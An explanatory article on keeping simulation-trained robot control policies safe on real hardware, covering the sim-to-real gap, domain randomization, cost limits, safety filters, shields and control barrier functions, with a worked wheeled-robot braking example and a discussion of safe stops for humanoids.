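# Restricting simulation-trained robot policies to safe actions

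## Why policies are trained in simulation, and what changes on the real robot

A robot policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Engineers increasingly let a computer learn this rule in a simulator, a program that calculates how a robot and its surroundings would move, because a crash there does no damage. The finished policy then runs on a real robot, where the same mistake can break the robot's leg or injure a bystander. To lower that risk, engineers often restrict the policy to actions they judge safe by narrowing its choices, penalising risky behaviour during training, or checking each action before it reaches the motors. How well these restrictions work depends on the sim-to-real gap, the differences between the simulator and the real robot in its real surroundings.

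### States, observations, actions and rewards

The state is the full physical condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including quantities that nobody measures, such as the floor's grip. The robot has only an observation, the readings from its cameras, joint sensors and other instruments. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a camera image that shows an object's shape but leaves its mass and friction uncertain. The policy responds to the observation with an action, a command such as a target angle for each joint. The action changes the state, the sensors deliver a new observation, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times a second.

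Most simulation-trained policies are learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The designer writes a reward function that gives each step a number, such as a high number for walking forwards at the requested speed. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, to increase the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sum contains no term for safety unless the designer adds one.

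For example, a wheeled robot might drive straight towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its state is its speed, its distance from the wall and the grip of its tyres, and its observation is the readings of a range sensor and a wheel counter. Every 0.1 s the policy chooses an acceleration, which the robot holds until the next choice. In the simulator the strongest braking is 4 m/s², so the robot can stop from 2 m/s in 0.5 s, or five choices, over 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 m. If the reward is higher the sooner the robot arrives in front of the wall, reinforcement learning will tend to produce a policy that brakes as late as is possible in the simulator, about 0.5 m from the wall. This leaves almost no margin if the simulator is slightly wrong.

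### Why training happens in simulation

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, and most of the early ones fail. Gao and colleagues write that trials on hardware take time, equipment, energy and the human effort of supervising and resetting the robot, and that a failure can leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. For legged robots, the danger is greatest early in training, when the algorithm tries actions more or less blindly. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) lists protecting hardware from such exploratory actions as one benefit of simulators. A simulator is also easy to reset and supplies exact positions and contact forces. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) notes in its monograph *Physical AI* that simulators can create rare and dangerous states on demand.

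According to *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Figure AI trained the walking controller for its Figure 02 humanoid by running thousands of simulated copies of the robot in parallel, collecting years' worth of experience in a few hours. Each copy had different physical parameters, and the simulation included varied terrain, changes in how the motors responded, trips, slips and shoves. One neural network learned to control all the copies. The company then loaded it onto real robots without further training and showed ten of them walking with the same network. This is some evidence that the policy can handle small differences between robots, although the announcement doesn't include a count of falls.

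Figure AI has since scaled up the method, training the balance controller in *Introducing Helix 02* entirely in simulation across more than 200,000 parallel environments. The company credits the controller with executing every motion smoothly, safely and stably. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the demonstration came with no data on error rates or on how many attempts the footage took, so the safety claim rests on the company's word. Figure AI was more cautious in an earlier announcement, writing that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots".

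### Four ways in which the real robot differs

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the gap between simulation and the real world from the gap in a given policy's performance between them, and points out that a robust policy can perform well in both even though the simulator is wrong. But training can reward a policy for relying on the simulator's errors, for instance on simulated contacts that stick where real ones would slide.

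The most obvious errors are in how the robot moves. A motor's torque depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under load and with age, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries. A robot that accelerates a joint hard may therefore get less torque than the same command produced in training. The ground matters as much. Soft terrain takes a lot of computation to simulate, so designers often train walking policies on rigid, flat surfaces, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that the resulting policies fail on carpet or grass. For the wheeled robot, a dusty floor that allows braking at only 2.5 m/s² lengthens the stop from 0.5 m to 0.8 m, so a policy that starts braking half a metre from the wall will hit it.

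Sensor errors also differ between simulation and the real robot. Depth cameras lose their readings on shiny or transparent surfaces, so a real robot approaching a glass wall may receive no distance reading, whereas in simulation it always received one. Simulators often add errors to their sensor readings, but many draw them from a bell curve of fixed width, independently at each step. Aljalbout and colleagues describe real errors as depending on range, surface and motion, and persisting from one reading to the next. This persistence matters for safety because a policy can average out independent errors over several readings, but glass may spoil every reading in a row.

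Delay is easy to overlook because many simulators advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action, so no simulated time passes while the policy computes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a real robot keeps moving during sensing, computation and communication, so the measurement behind each command is outdated by the time the command arrives. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, measured more than 50 ms between command and movement on the Mini Pupper 2, a cheap four-legged robot. At 2 m/s, the wheeled robot travels 10 cm in 50 ms.

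How much a delay hurts depends on the policy. *LoComposition* (2026) compares two simulated quadruped policies, both trained without delay. One had learned a bouncing gait, with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, while the other always kept a foot down. The bouncing policy had mastered harder terrain in simulation, but with a 20 ms delay its error in following the commanded speed rose from 0.17 to 0.47, while the other policy's rose from 0.19 to 0.26. In one rough-terrain run with the delay, the bouncing robot tipped over after about five seconds. The bouncing policy also transferred worse to hardware. It had scored better in simulation by using a gait that left little margin for late commands. A known delay is less of a problem because it can be included in training. Weddington and colleagues trained with the average delay, gave the network a sense of time, and obtained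 a gait that withstood a further 320 ms of delay.

The remaining source is everything the simulator does not contain. Many real robots slow to a controlled stop when they lose too many radio packets. Engineers almost never simulate this, so the policy has not been trained for a situation in which its commands have no effect. The Shanghai monograph gives a hypothetical example in which robots that open office drawers keep stalling at one site, although the simulated robot opens the same drawer easily. Engineers pull the drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. Adjusting the model's existing friction or mass values cannot reproduce these parts, so someone has to add them to the model. Similarly, the wheeled robot's simulator contains a floor and a wall but no person who might step between the robot and the wall.

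### Domain randomization and the trouble with averages

The usual defence is domain randomization, in which the designer trains one policy across many simulators with randomly varied parameters, in the hope that the real robot behaves like one of them. *Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) varies a simulated Unitree A1 quadruped's friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.5, its mass between 60 and 150 per cent of the standard value, and its motors' torque limit between 15 and 25 newton-metres. Designers can also vary sensing and delay. For a quadrotor that flies through moving gaps, *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) shifts the perceived corners of the gap by up to 10 pixels and gives each simulated flight a constant delay, drawn at random between 30 and 40 ms.

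Aljalbout and colleagues credit the technique with contributing to some of the field's best-known results, including drone racing at the level of human champions. Its weakness as a safety measure is that it optimises the average reward over all the simulators. Suppose the designer of the wheeled robot trains in ten simulators, nine with braking at 4 m/s² and one with the dusty floor's 2.5 m/s². A policy that starts to brake 0.6 m from the wall stops 10 cm short of it in nine simulators and crashes in the tenth. If early arrival earns enough reward, this policy earns a higher average reward than a more careful one, and training will select it. But the real robot runs on only one floor, and if that floor is dusty, the robot will hit the wall every time.

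Widening the ranges does not solve this problem. The Physical Intelligence Team notes that a range containing the true value helps little if random draws almost never fall near that value, and that very wide ranges produce cautious policies without necessarily removing the failures that occur in use. It recommends reporting performance for groups of conditions alongside the average, which would reveal the poor performance on the dusty floor in the example. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, policies trained with randomization alone did not transfer to new environments, even though those environments were also simulated.

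### Where in the control loop actions can be restricted

On a real robot, software first turns raw sensor readings into an observation. The policy computes an action from it, and a faster low-level controller converts that action into motor currents. In Helix 02, for example, one network sets target positions for the joints 200 times a second, and another sends motor commands 1,000 times a second to follow them. Vendors often build further filters and current limits into the motor electronics, where the engineer can't change them. The robot's motion may therefore differ from the action the policy outputs.

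Engineers can restrict actions at three points around this loop. The earliest is the design of the action space, the list or range of commands that the policy can issue. Yu and colleagues allowed each target joint angle of the A1 to change by less than 0.2 between consecutive steps. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) went further with a wheeled robot that also has propellers. It held the policy's command for a speed difference between the wheels at zero, because that command caused unintended turning on the real machine. Such limits are simple and always in force, but they don't change with the situation. Forward acceleration is harmless ten metres from the wall and disastrous at half a metre, and a limit strict enough for half a metre would keep the robot from ever getting near the wall.

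A designer can instead change the training objective to penalize collisions, large or jerky actions, or high speed. The policy can then learn to accelerate far from the wall and brake near it. But it can still take any action, so nothing stops a dangerous one at run time if the policy misjudges a state it rarely encountered in training.

A safety filter is a run-time check between the policy and the motors. It compares each proposed action with the safe action set, which contains the actions that still leave the robot a way to stay safe, and changes any action outside that set. The comparison uses the current observation, so a noisy or late sensor can cause errors in the filter as easily as in the policy. Aljalbout and colleagues count safety mechanisms that exist only on the real robot, such as virtual walls, among the causes of the sim-to-real gap, because these mechanisms alter the robot's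 behaviour in ways the policy did not encounter in training.

The A1 experiments combined all three kinds of restriction. Besides the cap on joint changes, the reward penalized large actions, and a fall ended the simulated run, so the robot earned no further reward. At run time, a learned estimator predicted how safe the robot would be after one more step of the ordinary policy. If the prediction was below a threshold, control switched to a second policy that Yu and colleagues had trained only to keep the robot upright. The procedure for tuning those thresholds in a new environment still allowed up to two unsafe trials.

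### A rule for every action and a limit on average cost

A safety constraint on a policy can mean one of two things. It can require every command that reaches the motors to belong to a permitted set, so that a single exception violates the constraint. Or it can limit the expected cost of a run. In that case, the designer assigns a cost to unsafe events, say 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else, and requires the expected discounted total, c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, to be at most a chosen limit d.

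A policy can meet a cost limit and still crash. If the wheeled robot's limit is d = 0.1 and costs are not discounted, the policy that crashes in one simulator out of ten has an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and passes. Discounting loosens the limit further, because with γ = 0.99 a collision after a hundred choices, or ten seconds of driving, counts as only 0.37 of a collision. This kind of limit is a natural choice for gradual harms such as wear or wasted energy, where the total matters, but it suits a collision with a person much less well.

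The cost limit also applies to an average over simulators, which may be lower than the cost on the real robot. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hardware by training policies with domain randomization under a cost limit, then running them on a remote-controlled race car in five trials and on a Unitree Go1 quadruped in ten. The policies stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines. The paper attributes this to the averaging and the simulators' limited precision. Its own method, also called SPiDR, adds a cost wherever the randomized simulators predict different next states.

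A rule that applies to every action avoids the averaging, but determining which actions to permit still requires a model of the robot. If that model assumes braking at 4 m/s², the rule will let the wheeled robot drive at full speed until it is half a metre from the wall, whether the floor is clean or dusty.

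## What makes an action safe

A rule that forbids only actions that cause a collision before the next choice does not protect a robot that cannot stop at once. Suppose the wheeled robot is 0.3 m from the wall and still driving at 2 m/s. If it coasts, neither accelerating nor braking, it covers 0.2 m in the next 0.1 s and ends the step 0.1 m short of the wall, so the rule permits coasting. But the robot needs 0.5 m to stop, so the collision was unavoidable even before it coasted. Full braking from 0.3 m would only have slowed it to about 1.3 m/s at impact.

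An action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a disaster. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. A safety check therefore has to determine whether the robot could still stay safe after taking the action.

### Failure sets, recoverable states and safe actions

*The Safety Filter*, a review of run-time safety checks by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), expresses this idea mathematically. Let x be the state, u the action, and U the set of all actions the robot can physically perform. A model predicts the next state as f(x, u, w), where w stands for everything the model leaves uncertain, such as wind, motor wear and the model's errors. The designer assumes that w always lies within some set W.

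The failure set F contains the states that the designer has declared unacceptable. For the wheeled robot, F is the set of states where the distance to the wall is negative, so stopping with the bumper just touching the wall counts as safe.

A state is recoverable if some way of choosing actions keeps the robot out of F forever, whatever values w takes within W. Hsu and colleagues call the set of all recoverable states the maximal safe set, written R here. All states in F are unrecoverable, and so are many states outside it, such as that of the wheeled robot at 0.3 m and 2 m/s. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not yet hit anything but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

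The safe action set contains the actions that lead only to recoverable states:

S(x) = {u in U : f(x, u, w) is in R for every w in W}

S(x) contains at least one action whenever x is recoverable, because if every action from x might lead out of R, x would not be recoverable.

A fallback policy is a controller that takes over when the filter rejects an action. For the wheeled robot, it can be full braking until the robot stops. The filter may never need to use the fallback, but according to Hsu and colleagues, it must preserve the option of using it later.

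The practical difficulty is finding a set of recoverable states large enough for a robot to work in. Some recoverable states are easy to find. A robot that stands still in a room where nothing else moves will never collide with anything, so all its stationary positions are recoverable, but a robot confined to them is useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic.

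### The wheeled robot at 0.75 m

With the simulator's braking of 4 m/s² and no uncertainty, the wheeled robot needs v²/8 metres to stop from a speed of v. A state in which it is driving towards the wall is therefore recoverable if the distance to the wall is at least v²/8. (This assumes that the brakes hold the wheels still once the robot has stopped, and that it cannot steer. A robot that could swerve might recover from 0.3 m.)

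Now put the robot 0.75 m from the wall at 2 m/s. If it accelerates at a for one step of 0.1 s, it covers 0.2 + 0.005a metres and its speed becomes 2 + 0.1a. Adding the distance it would then need to stop gives the total space that the action requires:

0.2 + 0.005a + (2 + 0.1a)²/8

The action is safe if this total is at most 0.75 m.

| Action for one step | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance then needed to stop | Total | Safe at 0.75 m? |
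|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 0.18 m | 1.6 m/s | 0.32 m | 0.5 m | Yes |
| Coast | 0.2 m | 2 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.7 m | Yes |
| Accelerate at 0.89 m/s² | 0.204 m | 2.089 m/s | 0.546 m | 0.75 m | Just |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.21 m | 2.2 m/s | 0.605 m | 0.815 m | No |

Setting the total equal to 0.75 and solving for a gives the largest permitted acceleration, about 0.89 m/s², so the safe action set in this state runs from full braking to that value. If the policy proposes 2 m/s², a filter can prevent a collision with the wall by lowering the command to 0.89 m/s² or by handing control to the fallback policy, which brakes.

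The set of safe actions changes with every step. If the robot coasts from 0.75 m, it is 0.55 m from the wall at the next step and must then brake at 2.9 m/s² or harder. If it accelerates at 0.89 m/s² instead, full braking is the only safe action left.

These calculations cover only the end of each step, but Hsu and colleagues caution that a robot must also be safe during the step. If the wheeled robot is safe at the end of a step, it was safe throughout, because it only moves towards the wall and is closest to it at the end. But a robot arm swinging quickly past a post may be clear of it at the start and end of a step and still hit it in between.

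### Motor limits, cost limits and predictions of failure

Motor limits determine U, the set of actions that the robot can perform at all. If the wheeled robot's motors and brakes allow accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s², that range is the same everywhere in the room. The safe action set is the part of U that is allowed in the robot's current state. When the robot is moving towards the wall at 2 m/s, the safe action set is the whole range at 10 m from the wall, only full braking at 0.5 m, and empty at 0.3 m. Motor limits also affect which actions are safe, because weaker brakes make fewer states recoverable.

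A cost limit constrains only the average over many runs. Hsu and colleagues describe a related requirement, which limits the probability of ever entering the failure set to a small number δ. With δ = 0.01, one run in a hundred may fail even if every assumption holds. They find this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where little is at stake, but are more sceptical about self-driving cars, because a car that always fails in some rare situation can still have a low overall failure rate.

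An action in the safe action set has to work for every w in W, however improbable, so the designer has to judge which events the robot must withstand. If W is too small, the robot may encounter events outside it. If W is very large, for instance because the designer assumes that pedestrians will do the worst thing possible, the robot may find no safe way to move through a crowd. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

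A robot can be in a recoverable state even when its current policy is correctly predicted to crash. Suppose a policy always waits until it is 0.4 m from the wall before braking. When the robot is 0.75 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, this policy will crash, but a different policy could still stop in time. A filter could let the first policy coast for one more step and intervene at the next. If the filter treated the predicted crash as proof that coasting was unsafe, it would intervene sooner than necessary.

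A prediction of success is more informative, because if a policy would keep the robot out of the failure set for good, whatever w turns out to be, the state must be recoverable. Many filters apply this reasoning to the fallback policy. They simulate the proposed action followed by the fallback, and permit the action if the robot reaches a known safe state, such as standing still, without failing on the way. *The Safety Filter* points out that this test can reject safe actions. If the fallback brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it needs a metre to stop from 2 m/s, so the filter would reject coasting at 0.75 m even though braking harder afterwards would stop the robot in time. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) therefore compares three such filters by the sets in which each remains inactive.

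### When stopping is dangerous

Braking is a good fallback for the wheeled robot because it stays still once stopped, even without power. Many factory arms also stay still without power, so engineers can usually make them safe by cutting it. A humanoid, however, keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting the power to its motors can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. ISO, the international standards body, uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

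Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, put the average humanoid at 66 kg and 163 cm, so one that toppled at full length could hit anyone within about 1.6 m of its feet. They warn that a machine of this weight is likely to tumble or slump after a catastrophic failure and trap whatever is underneath, and that most existing robot standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable without active balancing. The danger seems to lie mostly in the future. Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 story carried by Mint, that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. But few humanoids have worked close to people, and some models now approach 90 kg.

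A standing humanoid may be in a recoverable state, but only because it can keep moving its joints. Setting every motor to zero torque is harmless for many arms, but it makes a standing humanoid fall, so it is outside the humanoid's safe action set whenever someone is close enough to be hit. The humanoid's fallback policy therefore has to move the joints.

*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, recounts that the company first connected its humanoid robot Digit to an external safety controller, and that Digit would fall if communication failed. This created risks the company had not accounted for. It then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps power on while the machine slows down and removes it only afterwards, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Agility still didn't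 consider Digit safe enough to work among people, and kept the robots it deployed behind physical barriers.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is the first version designed to work without those barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it detects people nearby and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, it moves aside or stands still when someone is at a distance and may fold its legs and sit when a person comes very close. Sitting low reduces the distance the robot can fall. Claims Journal still describes legged humanoids as less predictable than comparable wheeled robots and riskier near people.

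The time needed to sit down matters for the same reason as the wheeled robot's braking distance. If sitting down took two seconds, a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s would cover three metres in that time, so the robot would have to start while the person was still more than three metres away. It would also need power and working joints throughout.

Neura Robotics, a German company, has a different plan for joint failures in its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The collapse is meant to keep the fall away from bystanders. It would count as a failure if the failure set contained every fall, but it could be a legitimate fallback if the set contained only falls that strike a person, provided that nobody is close enough to be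 under it. Mint reports no test of how reliably the robot falls this way.

Other makers avoid the problem by putting the robot on wheels. Dexmate places the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep the centre of mass low, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says that the robot "will not fall". ISO expects to publish safety requirements for balancing robots by mid-2028. The draft covers only industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not define a safe stop in a home.

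### The guarantee and its five premises

If a filter permits only actions in the safe action set, engineers can argue that the robot will never cause a serious harm. The argument has five premises:

1. The robot starts in a recoverable state.
2. Every action that the robot executes is in the safe action set, and the check finishes in time.
3. The model covers the real motion, so that the state that actually follows an action is always among those that the model predicts for it.
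4. The measured state is accurate enough for the check to give the right answer.
5. The failure set names every harm that matters.

The conclusion follows by induction: the robot starts in a recoverable state, and each step from a recoverable state leads to another. In any recoverable state, at least one safe action exists, so the filter can permit an action. Because the measurement is accurate enough and the check finishes in time, the action the robot executes is in the safe action set. Every next state the model predicts for that action is therefore recoverable, and the real next state is one of them. Since no recoverable state is in the failure set, the robot never enters the failure set. The failure set covers every harm that matters, so no such harm occurs.

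Hsu and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for filters built around a fallback policy. It holds for every task policy, including one that constantly proposes dangerous actions. The guarantee doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network that proposes the actions or to know how well its training went, which is a large part of why safety filters are appealing for learned controllers. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, argue for them because data-driven methods often offer few formal guarantees of their own.

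Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee only states the conditions under which a system will avoid a specified class of failures. They are replying to some critics' objection that such proofs aim at absolute safety, an impossible standard. Makers of self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions they have designed a vehicle to handle, which may include the type of road, the weather and the time of day.

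The theorem's conditions can be quite specific. In one application, a mobile robot explores a building without a map, and its sensors gradually identify free space. The filter permits an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop within the space already identified as free. Hsu and colleagues prove that this robot never collides, provided that it starts at rest in free space, knows its exact position, moves exactly as the model predicts and never mistakes an obstacle for free space. They also assume that nothing else in the building moves, so the proof would not hold if a person walked into space the robot had already marked as free.

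Each premise can fail while the others hold. The wheeled robot that has coasted from 0.75 m to 0.55 m must brake at 2.9 m/s² or harder. If the check finishes one step late and the robot keeps coasting, it will have only 0.35 m left and will hit the wall, even though the filter would have chosen the correct action. If the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the robot can crash even when every check finishes on time.

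Measurement errors can do the same. If the range sensor reads 0.75 m when the true distance is 0.69 m, the filter will permit coasting, which leaves 0.49 m for a stop that needs 0.5 m. If the maximum error is known, the designer can guard against it by requiring an action to be safe in every state consistent with the readings. With an error of up to 10 cm either way, a reading of 0.75 m could mean a true distance of 0.65 m, so the filter would have to require braking at about 0.93 m/s² or harder. Without this safeguard, it would permit acceleration at the same reading. The safeguard protects the robot only if the real error stays within 10 cm.

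The premise about the failure set is the hardest to check by calculation, because the proof takes the designer's list of failures as given. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* gives the example of a robot pouring hot water, which is fine if it goes into a mug but harmful if it goes onto someone's hand. The arm may move almost the same way in both cases. If the failure set lists only collisions and falls, the filter can prevent every listed failure and still let the robot scald someone.

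## Safe action sets calculated from a model of the robot

One inequality defines the wheeled robot's safe action set, because the robot moves along a line and its stopping distance has a simple formula. No such formula exists for an arm with seven joints that works beside a person, so engineers use one of several other methods. Some do nearly all the calculation before the robot starts, while others repeat it before every action. The methods also require very different amounts of knowledge about the robot and its surroundings.

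### Choosing the type of command

The simplest restriction limits the type and size of the commands the policy can issue. The designer needs little more than the robot's data sheet and has nothing to calculate in advance. At run time, the software only has to reduce any command that exceeds its limit.

The type of command turns out to matter a great deal. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, trained more than 250 policies in simulation to reach for a point or push a wooden box with a Franka arm, which has seven joints. They compared 13 types of command. In one, the policy set the torque of each joint directly. In the other 12, it set target positions or velocities, either for the joints or for the hand, and a conventional controller converted these into torques. For joint targets, the conversion is

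τ = K(q* − q) + D(q̇* − q̇)

where τ is the torque, q and q̇ are the measured joint angles and velocities, q* and q̇* are their targets, and K and D set the arm's stiffness and damping. On the real arm this controller ran 1,000 times a second and the policy only 60 times, so the controller could correct many small errors between one action and the next.

The researchers could not train a torque policy for pushing that was safe to run on the real arm. They tried penalties during training and a higher control frequency, but the policies remained jerky or aggressive, and pushing keeps the hand close to a hard table. They did run torque policies on the reaching task, where there was less to hit.

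They also measured how often each policy's commands broke the arm's motion limits, such as those on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Policies that set joint positions broke a limit at every step in both tasks, and their success at reaching fell from 100 per cent in simulation to 6 per cent on the real arm. Policies that set joint velocities never broke a limit while reaching, and they succeeded every time on the real arm. In the pushing task, they broke a limit in 66 per cent of steps but completed 90 per cent of real pushes. The variant with the fewest violations in pushing, at 3 per cent of steps, moved the previous position target by a small, bounded amount at each step, but it completed only 36 per cent of real pushes.

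On the real arm, a rate limiter smoothed all commands except torques. When the researchers added the same limiter to the simulator, training deteriorated badly. They attribute this to the limiter making the result of an action depend on earlier commands as well as the current state, which breaks an assumption of the learning algorithm.

These limits protect the motors and gears, but an arm can obey all of them and still press the box against someone's hand.

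### Shields for systems with a finite number of states

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) calculate a shield, which lists the allowed actions for each state. The designer supplies a rule written in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for ideas such as "always" and "at the next step". The designer also supplies an abstraction, which is a coarse model of everything the surroundings might do after each action.

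The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If nobody draws any water, three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, which would fill a tank that already held 94. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The computer derived both thresholds, neither of which appears in the rule.

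To find the safe actions, the computer treats control as a game between the controller, which chooses actions, and the surroundings, which determine which of the outcomes in the abstraction happens next. The controller loses if the system ever breaks the rule. The computer starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes any state from which the surroundings can force the system out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does. Removing a state can make others unrecoverable, so the computer repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. The remaining states are the recoverable ones, and the allowed actions are those that lead only to remaining states. This applies the previous section's definition of the safe action set to a system small enough for a computer to check every case.

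The tank's game has 602 states, and calculating its shield took less than a second. At run time the shield only has to track the state and look up the list of safe actions. The abstraction can also leave out anything that does not affect the rule, such as how much energy the tank's heater uses. In a simulated driving task, the shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the experiment. All the experiments were simulations, and most were simple, such as grid mazes and a video game.

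The proof depends on the third premise of the safety argument, that the model covers the real motion, so it holds only while the surroundings stay within the abstraction. If the real inflow reached 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overflow the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, so the shield doesn't have to prevent a failure that follows from it.

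To build such a shield for the wheeled robot, a designer would have to divide distance and speed into cells and assume the worst value in each cell. With cells 10 cm wide, the shield might have to treat a robot 0.75 m from the wall as if it were only 0.7 m away. At 2 m/s, the shield would therefore rule out any acceleration, although 0.89 m/s² is safe. Smaller cells reduce this unnecessary margin but increase the number of states.

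Sometimes the designer has recordings of a system but no abstraction. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from a dataset and a list of unsafe states. For each action in each state, the method calculates the highest probability, consistent with the data, of breaking the safety rule. It permits only actions that can still meet the rule with at least a chosen probability. This guarantee is the weaker kind, which only limits the probability of failure.

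### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids dividing the states into cells. It is a formula h(x) that is zero or positive in the states where the designer wants the robot to stay and negative in all others. For the wheeled robot, a natural choice is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2b)

Here d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the strongest braking, 4 m/s². At 0.75 m and 2 m/s, h is 0.25 m.

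The filter keeps h from becoming negative by limiting how fast it can fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses the positive number α. A quantity that satisfies this condition is always at least h(0)e^(−αt), where h(0) is its starting value, so it never falls below zero if it starts at or above zero. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that "the closer the robot comes to the boundary ...".

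To turn the condition into a limit on acceleration, note that d falls at the rate v and that v changes at the rate a. Therefore

dh/dt = −v − va/b

Substituting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

When h reaches zero, the limit is −b, which is full braking. The brakes can provide this, so the robot can always obey the rule. Finding h is difficult, but the designer does it in advance, and at run time the filter only evaluates one short formula.

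The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. When the robot is 0.75 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, α = 5 (per second) requires it to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, although coasting would be safe. With α = 10, the robot may accelerate at up to 1.0 m/s², slightly above the safe limit of 0.89 m/s². If it accelerates at 1.0 m/s² for its usual 0.1 s, it covers 0.205 m, reaches 2.1 m/s and then needs 0.551 m to stop. The total is 0.756 m, which is 6 mm more than the available distance, so the robot hits the wall.

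The algebra is correct, but the rule assumes the filter checks the robot continuously. At the start of the step, h is falling at 2.5 m/s, and 0.1 s at that rate would use up exactly the 0.25 m available. During the step the robot gains speed, so h falls faster. A continuous filter would reduce the acceleration straight away, but this one can't do so until the next step.

The same thing can happen to a stationary robot. When v is zero, acceleration does not immediately change h, so the rule permits the full 2 m/s² even with the bumper 1 mm from the wall. A continuous check would require braking almost immediately, but a robot that holds the command for 0.1 s would travel far enough, 1 cm, to hit the wall. The survey *Physical AI* lists consistent timing among the conditions for a barrier guarantee, along with a safe start, a valid model and barrier, and commands that the robot can carry out.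 A designer can shorten the time between checks, choose a smaller α or add a margin to h. Alternatively, the filter can calculate where the robot will be at the end of the step, as in the 0.75 m example of the previous section.

When a robot has several joints and must avoid several obstacles, each obstacle adds an inequality. For many robots these inequalities are linear in the command, so the filter can search for the command closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies all of them by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) describes this problem as solvable within milliseconds on robots. However, there may be no solution. If a forklift is closing in on the wheeled robot from behind, one inequality may require braking while another rules it out, even though each would be easy to satisfy alone.

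A suitable h is also hard to find for a robot with complicated dynamics. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates one by working backwards from the failure set. It divides the states into a grid and finds, for each grid point, how close the robot would come to failure if it acted as well as possible against the worst disturbance. This gives a value function that is positive where the robot can stay safe. The calculation takes place offline, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the filter then only needs to evaluate the stored function. The filter passes the policy's commands while the value is well above zero and takes evasive action when it is near zero. But the grid quickly becomes too large as the robot gains joints. Designers can train a neural network to approximate the value function, but the exact function's safety guarantee may not hold for the approximation.

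### Every position a person could reach

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) calculates every position that the body of a person next to a robot arm could reach before the arm stops, because nobody can reliably predict what the person will do. The calculation requires measurements of the person's joints with a known maximum error. It also assumes that no joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an ISO standard on where to place safeguards around machinery.

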